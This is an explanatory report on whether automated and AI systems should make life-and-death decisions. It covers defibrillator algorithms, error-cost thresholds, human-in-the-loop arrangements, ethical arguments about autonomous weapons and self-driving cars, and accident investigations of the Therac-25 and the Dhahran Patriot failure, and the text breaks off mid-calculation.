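# Should AI systems be trusted with life-and-death decisions when nobody intends harm?

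## What it means to give a machine a life-and-death decision

A life-and-death decision is a choice, including a choice not to act, that can foreseeably determine whether a particular person or group lives or dies. Doctors, drivers, pilots and soldiers make such choices, and machines have made a few of them for decades, such as whether to inflate an air bag or shock a heart with a defibrillator. With artificial intelligence, software now also drives cars, ranks patients, raises medical alarms and selects military targets. Most people who build and use these systems mean well, but some of the systems have still killed people.

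Delegating a decision to a machine means letting its output take effect without human approval, or with approval that people seldom withhold. "Decision" here doesn't imply a mind; a thermostat makes decisions in the same sense. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and argues that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter safeguards than tasks that can be redone. By that standard, the safeguards for life-and-death decisions should be among the strictest, because death is irreversible.

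### Four ways to share a decision

In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale from full human control to full automation, and most later schemes are based on it. Four arrangements cover the cases relevant to this report.

Some machines only advise a person, which is called decision support. Mitsubishi's early cruise-control system of 1992, for example, warned the driver of objects ahead but left the braking to the driver. Other machines choose an action and wait for a person to approve it, as most public defibrillators do before giving a shock. The person is then "in the loop". If the machine acts while a person watches and can interrupt, the person is "on the loop". Modern adaptive cruise control works this way, slowing the car by itself while the driver keeps a foot near the brake. If the machine acts alone, as an air bag does, the person is "out of the loop".

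The loop vocabulary became standard in the debate about weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used it to sort robots by whether they need a human command, allow a human override or need no human at all. But the same person can get different labels depending on which process is being described. In *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the term, DiNapoli (2026) points out that a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design may offer plenty of both.

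Despite these objections, the arrangements can still be distinguished in practice by what happens if the person does nothing. A machine that only advises or needs approval takes no action, while one subject to a veto goes ahead. Approval and veto can therefore look almost alike in a manual but produce opposite results when the person in charge freezes.

### The defibrillator

The automated external defibrillator (AED), the box on the wall of a railway station or gym, has analysed heart rhythms since the late 1970s. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device records the heart's electrical activity for a few seconds. Its algorithm then classifies the rhythm as shockable or not. The shockable rhythms are ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood, and one kind of very fast beat. A normal beat doesn't need a shock, and a shock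 can't restart a flat line. If the algorithm finds a shockable rhythm, the device charges itself and plays a warning to stand clear. On a semi-automatic model, a person then presses a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automatic model delivers it without anyone pressing a button.

A semi-automatic AED needs both the machine's finding and a person's action to deliver a shock. On most models, the user cannot override a finding of "no shock", so the machine alone can withhold one. These devices therefore have a human in the loop when they deliver a shock but not when they withhold one, and a patient who needs a shock can die without it.

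Such a device can fail to act when it should (a miss) or act when it shouldn't (a false alarm). *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) reviewed 3,448 rhythms that AEDs in Boston had recorded during cardiac arrests between 1995 and 1997. In 130 cases a shockable rhythm received no shock, while only two shocks were given wrongly. The reviewers traced 55 of the misses to the device and 70 to its operators, and could not classify the other five. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of paediatric cardiac arrests, found a similar pattern. The algorithm missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly flagged 3 of 1,515 others as shockable.

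Few people object to this. The task is narrow, experts can check the recordings afterwards, and the usual alternative is a bystander who cannot read a heart trace. Many newer systems do not meet one or more of these conditions.

### Fault without malice

When a machine kills someone, the death may result from malice, recklessness, negligence or an unforeseeable accident. Malice means the people behind the machine wanted the harm. Recklessness means they knew of a serious risk and went ahead without good reason. Negligence means they overlooked a risk that a careful person in their place would have caught. An accident is unforeseeable if reasonable care would not have revealed the danger.

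Good intentions rule out malice, but not recklessness or negligence. A hospital manager who cares deeply about patients is still reckless if she installs a triage program because the waiting room is full, despite having heard that it fails on children. An engineer who never thought to test the program on children is negligent.

In real cases, it is often hard to tell whether an error was foreseeable. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose AED first judged his rhythm correctly and then shocked him by mistake. His heart's lower chambers had paused, and the algorithm mistook the faint signal from the upper ones for ventricular fibrillation. The device treated signals as weak as 0.08 millivolts as fibrillation, a lower threshold than other models used. Nobody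 had reported this error from an AED outside a hospital before, but doctors had already seen atrial fibrillation mistaken for ventricular fibrillation on hospital monitors.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, faced the same difficulty on a larger scale when sorting incidents from a public database of AI harms. Hoffmann separates intentional from unintentional harm but acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless evidence suggests otherwise. Unintended harm here means harm that neither makers nor users sought, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Weapons are hard to classify this way because they exist to do harm. Hoffmann classifies targeting systems as harm by design, but the death of a civilian whom nobody meant to hit is still unintended.

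When kind people with working equipment cause deaths, it is often because they lack one fact. Ubiquity's *Can Robots Be Trusted?* describes a driver who sees a man climbing over the railing of a bridge and drags him back to stop what looks like a suicide. The man was trying to throw himself in front of a runaway trolley to save five children on the track below. The driver was quick, brave and well-meaning, but misunderstood the situation. Software also acts on assumptions about its situation, which its designers fixed in advance.

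This is also why trust in a machine differs from trust in a person. Trusting a friend or a doctor usually includes believing that they care what happens to you, and if they let you down through indifference, you feel betrayed. An AED, at least, has no good will to count on, so trusting it means expecting it to perform well under particular conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call matching trust to real ability "trust calibration". A manufacturer's sincerity is a reason to believe that it did not plant a fault, but it is very little evidence of how the product behaves on a wet night or with an unusual patient.

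### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Almost no detector is certain, so a designer has to choose how sure the system must be before it acts. Suppose it puts the probability of danger at *p*. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting does harm only when there is no danger, which gives an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding back does harm only when the danger is real, with an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is the cheaper course when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, and rearranging gives the rule:

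*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states it in this form for computer classifiers. Doctors know it as Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses the same algebra but writes it in terms of the benefit of treating the sick and the harm of treating the healthy.

If a false alarm has weight *F* = 1 and a miss has weight *M* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the system should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, acting and not acting are equally bad. Among 100 people at that probability, we would expect ten to be in danger and ninety not to be. Acting on all of them produces 90 false alarms, with a total weight of 90, and ignoring all of them produces ten misses, also with a total weight of 90. If someone raises *M* to 99, the threshold falls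 to 1/100 and the system should act above 1%, even though its sensors and software are the same.

The harm from each kind of error can be counted in deaths. Suppose that everyone in danger dies without an operation and survives with one, and that an unnecessary operation kills one person in 99. A miss is then 99 times as deadly as a false alarm, so the threshold for operating is a 1% risk. If 10,000 people each have a 5% risk, the system operates on everyone, saves the 500 who were in danger, and kills about 96 of the 9,500 who were not. If an unnecessary operation killed one person in nine instead, the threshold would be 10%. The system would operate on nobody and 500 people would die, fewer than the roughly 1,056 who would die if it operated on everyone.

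Both settings minimise the total number of deaths. Both also fix, before any patient arrives, roughly how many people will die because the machine acted and how many because it did not. Any threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if the designer never thought of it that way. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* shows that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk is counting an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. The arithmetic does not supply this ratio, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Someone who thinks it worse to kill a healthy person than to fail to save a sick one will set *F* higher and accept more deaths overall.

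Air bags have saved many people and killed some. In 1996 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimated that they had saved 1,664 people. It had also identified 31 crashes in which the passenger-side bag had fatally injured a child, and it called this a serious dilemma. Engineers redesigned the bags, and the risk of death for children in the front seat in frontal crashes was 45% lower than with the first generation. By NHTSA's later count, frontal air bags have saved more than 50,000 lives over 30 years.

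The American Heart Association has set accuracy goals for automated external defibrillators (AEDs). An AED should detect more than 90% of ventricular fibrillation and advise against a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, tested one model against those goals on 285 patients in and around Paris. It detected 657 of 692 episodes of fibrillation, or 94.9%, and correctly advised against a shock for all 16 normal rhythms, though 16 is too few to prove much about the 99% goal. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The standard allows a higher rate of missed fibrillation than of unnecessary shocks to normal rhythms. A miss can sometimes be corrected, because the device checks the rhythm again after two minutes of chest compressions.

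Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States never reach a patient, many because they deteriorate while staff offer them down the waiting list in order. Staff can skip the queue to place a kidney faster, but this passes over people who were ahead. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends when to do it. The system treats needlessly skipping the queue as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in it, so it recommends skipping once the risk of slow placement passes 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. Among the better-quality kidneys in the test data, the most accurate model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 that were hard to place and needlessly flagged 1,870 of the 13,612 others. At the same ratio, a cruder score based on a standard index of kidney quality found 485 fewer hard-to-place kidneys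 and needlessly flagged 1,111 more of the others. Better prediction can reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas changing the ratio moves the threshold and reduces one kind by increasing the other.

The rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. Pollack and colleagues therefore used their simpler, readable models' decisions only when the whole range of plausible probabilities fell on one side of the threshold. This settled 93.5% of cases and left 6.5% for further review. Human experts are meant to do that review, though in the study a more complex model stood in for them. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that in medicine, the classic formula counts the same harm twice when the disease is defined by the event the treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot.

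### When there is no time to approve

Human approval can guard against a badly chosen threshold or a wrong probability only if the person has enough time to check the machine's output. They must notice it, understand the situation well enough to form a separate judgement, and respond before it is too late for acting, or stopping the action, to help. With less time than that, the person can still press a button but cannot have checked anything. Approval is then a formality, and the machine or whatever happens by default determines the outcome.

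Air bags are the extreme case. They inflate within milliseconds of detecting a crash, typically one as severe as hitting a wall at 8 to 14 miles an hour, according to SlashGear's *Here's The Speed That A Vehicle's Air Bags Will Typically Deploy At*. Automatic emergency braking, under the definition NHTSA uses, applies the brakes if the driver has not. Aircraft cockpits long relied on alarms to warn pilots that the ground was close. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes the replacement of these alarms with systems that take control if the pilot does not.

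A person's approval of a machine's decision can be worth having when it covers something the person can judge in the time available. Someone in fibrillation loses roughly 7 to 10% of the chance of survival with each minute that passes without a shock, so a bystander using an AED can't wait for a cardiologist to confirm the device's diagnosis. Pressing the button doesn't check the diagnosis, but it does let the bystander first make sure nobody is touching the patient, which a person can see at a glance and the device can't.

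Military officials have openly argued that speed requires less human control. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy telling a Senate committee in 2020 that US forces needed to move from humans in the loop to humans on it, to operate "at the speed of relevance". The Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, later doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. Critics agree that speed limits human control, but see this as a reason to restrict the weapons. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop, and wants such weapons banned. Software agents raise a similar problem. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the user's role, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents that ask permission before risky steps.

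The argument has two limits. First, people can judge in advance what they cannot judge in the moment, by choosing the threshold, restricting where a system may operate and testing it. DiNapoli criticises the loop vocabulary for hiding this earlier work. Second, some deadlines can be changed. Fibrillation leaves little time to act, but an organisation that gives a reviewer hundreds of cases a day has set the time limit itself and could change it. Even with more time, reviewers may judge badly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives no warning, when the available evidence shows that the machine is wrong.

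### What could settle the question

Outcome data from roads and hospitals can show whether a system kills fewer people than the alternative, provided the comparison uses similar roads, similar patients and similar ways of recording harm. Even then, old records need careful interpretation. Pollack and colleagues note that records of kidney placement show what people did, which may not be what they should have done.

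Totals are little help in explaining why a particular person died. Accident investigators can reconstruct the events, from the sensor reading to the unheeded warning, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Their investigations cannot show how often it happens, because they do not examine journeys that ended safely. Collections of incidents have a similar gap. The database Hoffmann used holds more than 1,200 incidents, but it depends on journalists, who report what catches attention.

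Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by giving some people bad advice from a machine and others none, but the participants generally know that nobody will die. Researchers also give language models written dilemmas and record their answers and how consistent those answers are. These answers are weak evidence of what a model would do when connected to a ventilator or a car.

Even where machines make fewer mistakes than people, it takes moral argument to establish whether some decisions should stay with people. Counting deaths cannot settle the question, though data can disprove factual claims on which the argument may rest. Surveys show whom the public blames and what it will tolerate, which matters to a government writing rules, but the public may be wrong. The law determines who must test a system before use and who must pay after a death, and legal responsibility can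 differ from moral responsibility. Under strict liability, a maker pays without proof of fault, so a family can receive compensation even where there is a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer for the death but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

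## Arguments of principle for and against delegation

Philosophers have debated delegation mostly in connection with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Some have recently turned to decisions made by doctors and judges. Their objections differ in three ways. An objection to a machine that kills may not apply to one that rescues. Some objections depend on the machine making errors, while others would hold even if it made none. Some also apply to landmines, lotteries for scarce treatment or rigid bureaucratic rules, so anyone who accepts those practices has to narrow the objection or drop it.

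### Counting the lives saved

The simplest argument for delegation runs as follows:

1. A particular machine would cause fewer deaths than the people who now make the decision.
2. Nothing else about using it is bad enough to outweigh the lives it would save.
3. Therefore people should hand the decision over.

Delegation can reduce total deaths and still kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city and self-driving cars would kill 60. Perhaps 45 of those 60 would have died under human drivers too. Switching would then save 55 people and kill 15 who would have lived.

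Rejecting the machines also has victims, in this case the 55. They are easy to overlook because after an ordinary crash, nobody can be certain that a machine would have avoided it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, applies similar reasoning to war. It opposes a ban on these weapons, at least for now, because any argument for one would have to outweigh strong moral reasons for developing them.

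A regulator who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one should still approve the cars in the example, unless the regulator counts one death caused as worse than 55/15, or about 3.7, deaths not prevented.

One reply to the argument is that there may be a way to get the benefit without replacing people. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that if a machine could tell soldiers from civilians better than any human, armies should use it to advise soldiers and leave the decision to them. That would keep most of the benefit where people have time to take advice and follow it when it is good, but it would not work for an air bag, which must inflate before anyone could act on advice.

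The count of deaths also has to include indirect effects. A weapon that halves the civilian deaths in each war saves nobody if it makes wars twice as common. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, takes this possibility seriously because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers have less reason to avoid fighting. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that any large military advantage, including gunpowder, has this effect, so the objection would rule out nearly every new weapon.

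Some defenders of delegation do not base their case on total harm. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend killer robots within just war theory, the traditional ethics of war, which they take to reject simply adding up harms across different people.

### Machines that do not panic or seek revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that military robots could one day behave better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target. It feels no fear or anger. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it might report abuses by the humans in its unit. Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect.

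Arkin's evidence on how human soldiers behave comes from a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half would have reported a team member for unethical behaviour. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Arkin also lists the desire for revenge after heavy losses among the likely causes of war crimes. Arkin doesn't expect robots to be perfect, and *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* likewise requires only that they do better than the average human soldier.

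Machines lack the fear and desire for revenge that explain some wrongful killings, but they may kill wrongly for other reasons. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that a machine has to distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. It also has to recognise that men in some places carry guns as a matter of honour, and that children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. Sparrow doubted that computers could make such judgements without human-level general intelligence. AI has improved a great deal since then, so his doubt now needs testing on current systems. Arkin's own list of unsolved problems includes telling combatants from noncombatants and putting the laws of war into a form that machines can use.

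Emotion can also restrain people. Sharkey notes Human Rights Watch's concern that removing humans removes the chance of compassion, which can save civilians. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic, unemotional killing dehumanises its targets and weakens moral restraint in those who carry it out. Arkin's evidence gives this some support, since he describes how distance lets drone operators avoid thinking of their targets as human. Asaro adds that remote control already removes much of soldiers' fear by taking them out of danger, without handing the decision to a machine.

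The same reasoning appears in the case for self-driving cars, which do not get tired or lose their temper. Dombrovszki cites an estimate that human error causes over 90% of traffic accidents. Even if that is right, self-driving cars would prevent 90% of accidents only if they avoided those errors and made few of their own.

### Acting for the right reasons

Other philosophers object to delegation even where the machine performs well. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The first is that moral judgement requires abilities such as moral imagination, which they think a machine cannot have. The second is that anyone deciding a matter of life and death must act for the right reasons, and they argue that a machine should not decide because it cannot act for reasons of this kind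 at all.

Purves and colleagues illustrate the second objection with a sociopathic soldier, a case Dombrovszki quotes at length. The soldier fights in a just war and kills only those he may lawfully kill, but other people's suffering means nothing to him. Purves and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about sending him to war, and argue that the same unease should extend to a machine. The soldier already breaks no rules, so making machines more accurate would not answer this objection.

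The objection that AI systems lack moral motives is much weaker when applied to rescue. Most people would choose a superb surgeon who cares nothing for patients over a compassionate one who loses twice as many. We might think less of her as a person, but the patient needs a successful operation more than a well-motivated surgeon. An air bag has no motive at all, and it seems enough that engineers installed it for a good reason.

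Dombrovszki argues that the objection does not apply only to weapons, because self-driving cars may also face matters of life and death. A possible answer is that reasons matter most when someone means to kill, as with a weapon but not a car, whose designers are trying to avoid deaths. That answer exempts cars and defibrillators, so under it the objection cannot support a general rule against machines making life-and-death decisions.

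A landmine that spares children is open to an objection that a crude mine is not, because it chooses its victims without the right reasons, while a crude mine kills whoever steps on it. Purves and his co-authors accept this odd result, but allow that the smarter mine could still be better overall. They treat the lack of right reasons as a serious drawback that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh.

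### Dignity and killing by algorithm

Asaro, who wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, goes further and argues that killing a person can be legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that it is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether to take that life. On this view, because a machine cannot give this consideration, it must never start a lethal attack on its own, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to decide at all.

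One legal argument against delegation is that the laws of war need interpretation, unlike the rules of chess, which define legal moves exactly enough for a computer to apply. Under Red Cross guidance, for example, civilians lose protection from attack when they take a direct part in hostilities. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be intended to help one side against the other. Harm done in self-defence does not count. Asaro argues that applying such guidance requires understanding what people are doing and why, and that justice includes a right to question whether a rule fits the case.

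This standard is demanding for people too. Asaro wants them to have training, information and time, and says that someone who must rapidly approve a list of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton".

Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but thinks dignity is a poor basis for it. Dignity can mean a worth that nobody can lose, social standing, or the conditions of a decent life. Autonomous weapons may offend against dignity in many of these senses, but so do other weapons that cause terror and suffering. A civilian can live in dread of missiles whether a person or a program picks the targets. One version of the dignity objection, that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, does apply specifically to autonomous weapons. Sharkey is more convinced by the objection that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, which is about accuracy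 and would no longer apply if they could.

Landmines are consistent with Asaro's objection to killing by algorithm, since he describes them as precursors of autonomous weapons. Lotteries are a harder case for it. A hospital that draws lots for its last ventilator chooses arbitrarily, without considering the value of either patient's life, yet many people would consider the draw fair because it gives each patient the same chance. Nobody would think it fair to choose by lot whom to shoot. Arbitrariness alone therefore can't explain what is wrong with killing by algorithm, and the objection is strongest where someone is using force against a person who has a right not to be attacked.

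Rescue mostly falls outside Asaro's rule, which concerns initiating lethal force. An AED that wrongly withholds a shock lets a patient die but does not attack anyone. But Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions to deny healthcare.

### Someone to bear the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka considers similar cases in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), but with doctors and judges instead of soldiers. She argues from recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply for being human moral agents. In her view, a patient denied funding for a life-saving treatment deserves to have that decision made by someone who understands what it means for the patient's life, endorses it and takes responsibility for it. An AI system cannot do this, so leaving the decision to one wrongs the patient even if human experts would have reached the same answer.

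Susienka thinks delegation also harms the people who hand over the decision. Judges who have to pass each sentence themselves keep facing the question of whether the law is right, and they may stop asking it if they only relay a program's output. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes the related point that human judges can wonder what they would have done in the defendant's place.

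Susienka's argument is compatible with the view that a doctor can use a machine's prediction and still take responsibility for the decision, if the doctor really judges the case. But she doubts that people who could override a machine would do so often, given the pressure to conform and the wish to save time. Experiments and hospital records could test whether she is right.

The main difficulty with Susienka's objection is that keeping decisions with people may lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose an attentive doctor misses a treatable cancer that a program would have found. The patient has received recognition respect but may die because the program wasn't used. Susienka admits that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people from groups that courts have treated unfairly may prefer a machine. She doesn't show that losing recognition respect is worse than losing a life.

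Susienka also complains that a machine judges people by statistics about others, when they deserve to be judged on their own case. Doctors also estimate a patient's risk from the records of similar patients, and they would treat people worse if they refused to. Susienka can fairly demand that someone check whether the patient differs from those others in a way that matters. A clerk who applies a fixed formula without looking at the file fails to meet that demand, as does a bureaucracy that requires clerks to work this way, so the objection is as much about impersonal institutions as about AI.

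Susienka focuses on non-urgent decisions made by people with a duty to the person affected. Emergencies seem quite different, because a bystander who runs to fetch an AED for a stranger has already shown that the stranger's life matters, whether a person or the device classifies the heart rhythm.

### Trusting what nobody can explain

In his Scientific American article *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, Mark Bailey argues that AI lacks what would make it worthy of trust. He says that trusting someone means being able to predict what they will do and expecting them to act as they should. Many AI systems consist of networks with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the system made a particular choice. Bailey also argues that AI does not adjust its behaviour to ethical norms as people do.

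People can predict how a system will behave without being able to explain how it works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without fully understanding them, because experience showed how doses affected patients. Engineers can likewise measure how often an opaque program fails. Human explanations are also imperfect evidence, since a driver who explains a split-second swerve afterwards may be guessing at the reason. Nor does understanding how something works make it safe, as landmines show.

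Bailey's argument is more persuasive about unfamiliar situations. A system's good record supports trust only in conditions like those in which it was tested or used. If nobody knows what features the system relies on, it is hard to say which new conditions are similar enough. An explanation can help by showing, for example, that a program recognises pedestrians only when they are upright.

The objection that AI systems are unpredictable applies to machines that save lives as much as to machines that kill, because an unpredictable defibrillator is dangerous too. It would not apply to a machine that people knew to be perfectly accurate, since they could predict that it would choose correctly. In practice, it is hard to know that a machine is that accurate. Lotteries are also unpredictable, but they don't raise the same worry because the people who run them know the odds and intend the uncertainty.

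### Whom should a car protect?

Bailey illustrates the problem with a child who runs in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit the child or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. A human driver would react in an instant, and few people would blame them for reacting badly. But a designer can think about the choice for months and then apply the answer to every car the company sells.

Suppose that staying on course has a 30% chance of killing the child, while swerving has a 10% chance of killing the only passenger. A car designed to minimise expected deaths would swerve. A car designed to favour its passenger would stay on course if it gave the passenger's life more than three times the weight of the child's. Better sensors can make the two probability estimates more accurate, but someone must still choose the weight, as with the thresholds for alarms and shocks.

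In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive reportedly said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, and the company backed down after an outcry. Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018) also cites a survey in which people wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible but wanted their own car to protect them. A maker cannot satisfy both preferences in the same crash. If buyers rejected impartial cars and kept driving themselves, a rule meant to save lives could lead to deaths.

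Susienka describes two philosophers who reject this way of framing the issue. The Moral Machine experiment collected public preferences about whom self-driving cars should spare. John Harris objected that a widely shared preference for killing one person over another does not make the killing right. Nassim JafariNaimi argued that these puzzles reduce people to a few features, such as being fat, and that ethical theories are not "recipes for action".

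The puzzles also misrepresent driving. They usually fix the outcomes in advance, whereas a real car has uncertain information about who is in the road and what a swerve would do. They begin when it is too late to avoid harm, so they leave out the earlier choice to slow down near a school. Nautilus notes that ethically ambiguous driving situations are rare, and good driving should make them rarer. Spending most of the safety budget on them would probably save fewer lives than improving the brakes.

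Still, ordinary driving raises a milder form of the question of whom to favour. A car that moves away from an oncoming lorry may pass closer to a cyclist, which shifts a small risk from its passengers to the cyclist. Over millions of journeys, such shifts can affect who dies. Designers therefore have to decide how to share risk even if no car ever faces a choice between two certain deaths.

### Which premises need evidence

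Argument can expose inconsistency. Someone who rejects every decision made without the right reasons has to explain why air bags are acceptable, and someone who defends a weapon only by its accuracy has not answered Asaro's objection. Argument can also show that an objection is not absolute and that benefits could outweigh it. Purves and colleagues and Susienka accept that large enough benefits could justify delegation, so the size of the benefit matters to their view. Asaro does not accept this for lethal force, so casualty figures could not refute his position.

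Much of the remaining disagreement is factual. It takes data to show whether a given machine causes fewer deaths than people do, including people who use it as an adviser. Dombrovszki makes the same point about cars and weapons, saying that either could reduce deaths or increase them. Arkin's case depends on how machines perform among real civilians, and Bailey's on whether testing can reveal how a system will behave somewhere new. Asaro prefers that a machine advise and a person decide, but that arrangement is only as good as the person's ability to notice when the advice is wrong.

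## Accident investigations: how well-meant designs have killed people

Accident investigators trace a death back to the decisions that made it possible, which engineers often made years earlier for sensible reasons. In four well-documented cases, involving a radiation machine, a missile-defence battery, a self-driving test car and an airliner, nobody who built or ran the machines wanted to hurt the people who died.

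Only the test car used machine learning, which means engineers trained part of its software on examples instead of writing every rule themselves. The other three machines ran ordinary programs, but they are still relevant to AI because the worst mistakes were mostly about how people would use the machine and what would happen if it failed. Designers can make those mistakes with any kind of software. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, noted that most computer-related accidents had come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody had thought to include, rather than in the code. In a trained system, such an omission may be harder to find because there is no written rule for a reviewer to question.

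### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine for treating cancer. It could send a beam of electrons into shallow tumours. For deeper ones, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the machine would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable set for electrons, because nothing would then weaken or spread the beam before it reached the patient.

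The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The computer could already monitor the hardware, and some of the code came from earlier machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because, according to AECL, extensive testing had reduced them. Leveson and Turner point out that the analysis also put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

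On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a man an electron dose of 180 rads. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. The software had already begun to set up the beam for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and the routine doing this did not detect the change. A separate routine did, and it moved the turntable to the electron position. Nothing in the program checked that the two settings matched. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

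The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose detectors and made them read low. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to continue, just as the patient was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him, since the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, and he died five months after the accident.

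AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made and corrected the same typing error, and a second man received an overdose and died from it within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. Leveson and Turner describe the trigger as quick editing, which came naturally to an experienced operator. An engineer working carefully through a test might never have edited fast enough to cause the fault.

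The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited prescriptions in unusual ways sometimes blew its fuses three times a week, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. Because the same error occurred with and without the safeguard, the comparison is unusually good evidence that hardware interlocks would have prevented the Tyler deaths, although the two machines differed in other ways.

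Correcting the error would not have made the Therac-25 safe. The University of Washington's *Software Can Kill* recounts how a different flaw caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The patient should have received 86 rads in total. The program used a counter to show whether it still had to check the turntable's position, and zero meant that everything was in order. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. AECL later added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever error had caused it.

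Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three died as a result. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The published account relies on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and has little about how AECL developed the software.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery responsible for defending the area never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the system calculated time.

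After detecting a possible missile, the Patriot predicted where it would appear next and looked only in that area, known as the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second since startup, and the computer converted the count into seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, which can't represent one tenth exactly, just as decimal can't represent one third. The Patriot's computer worked with only 24 binary digits, so each tick of the clock came out about 0.0000000954 seconds short.

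The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the error had grown to:

100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks

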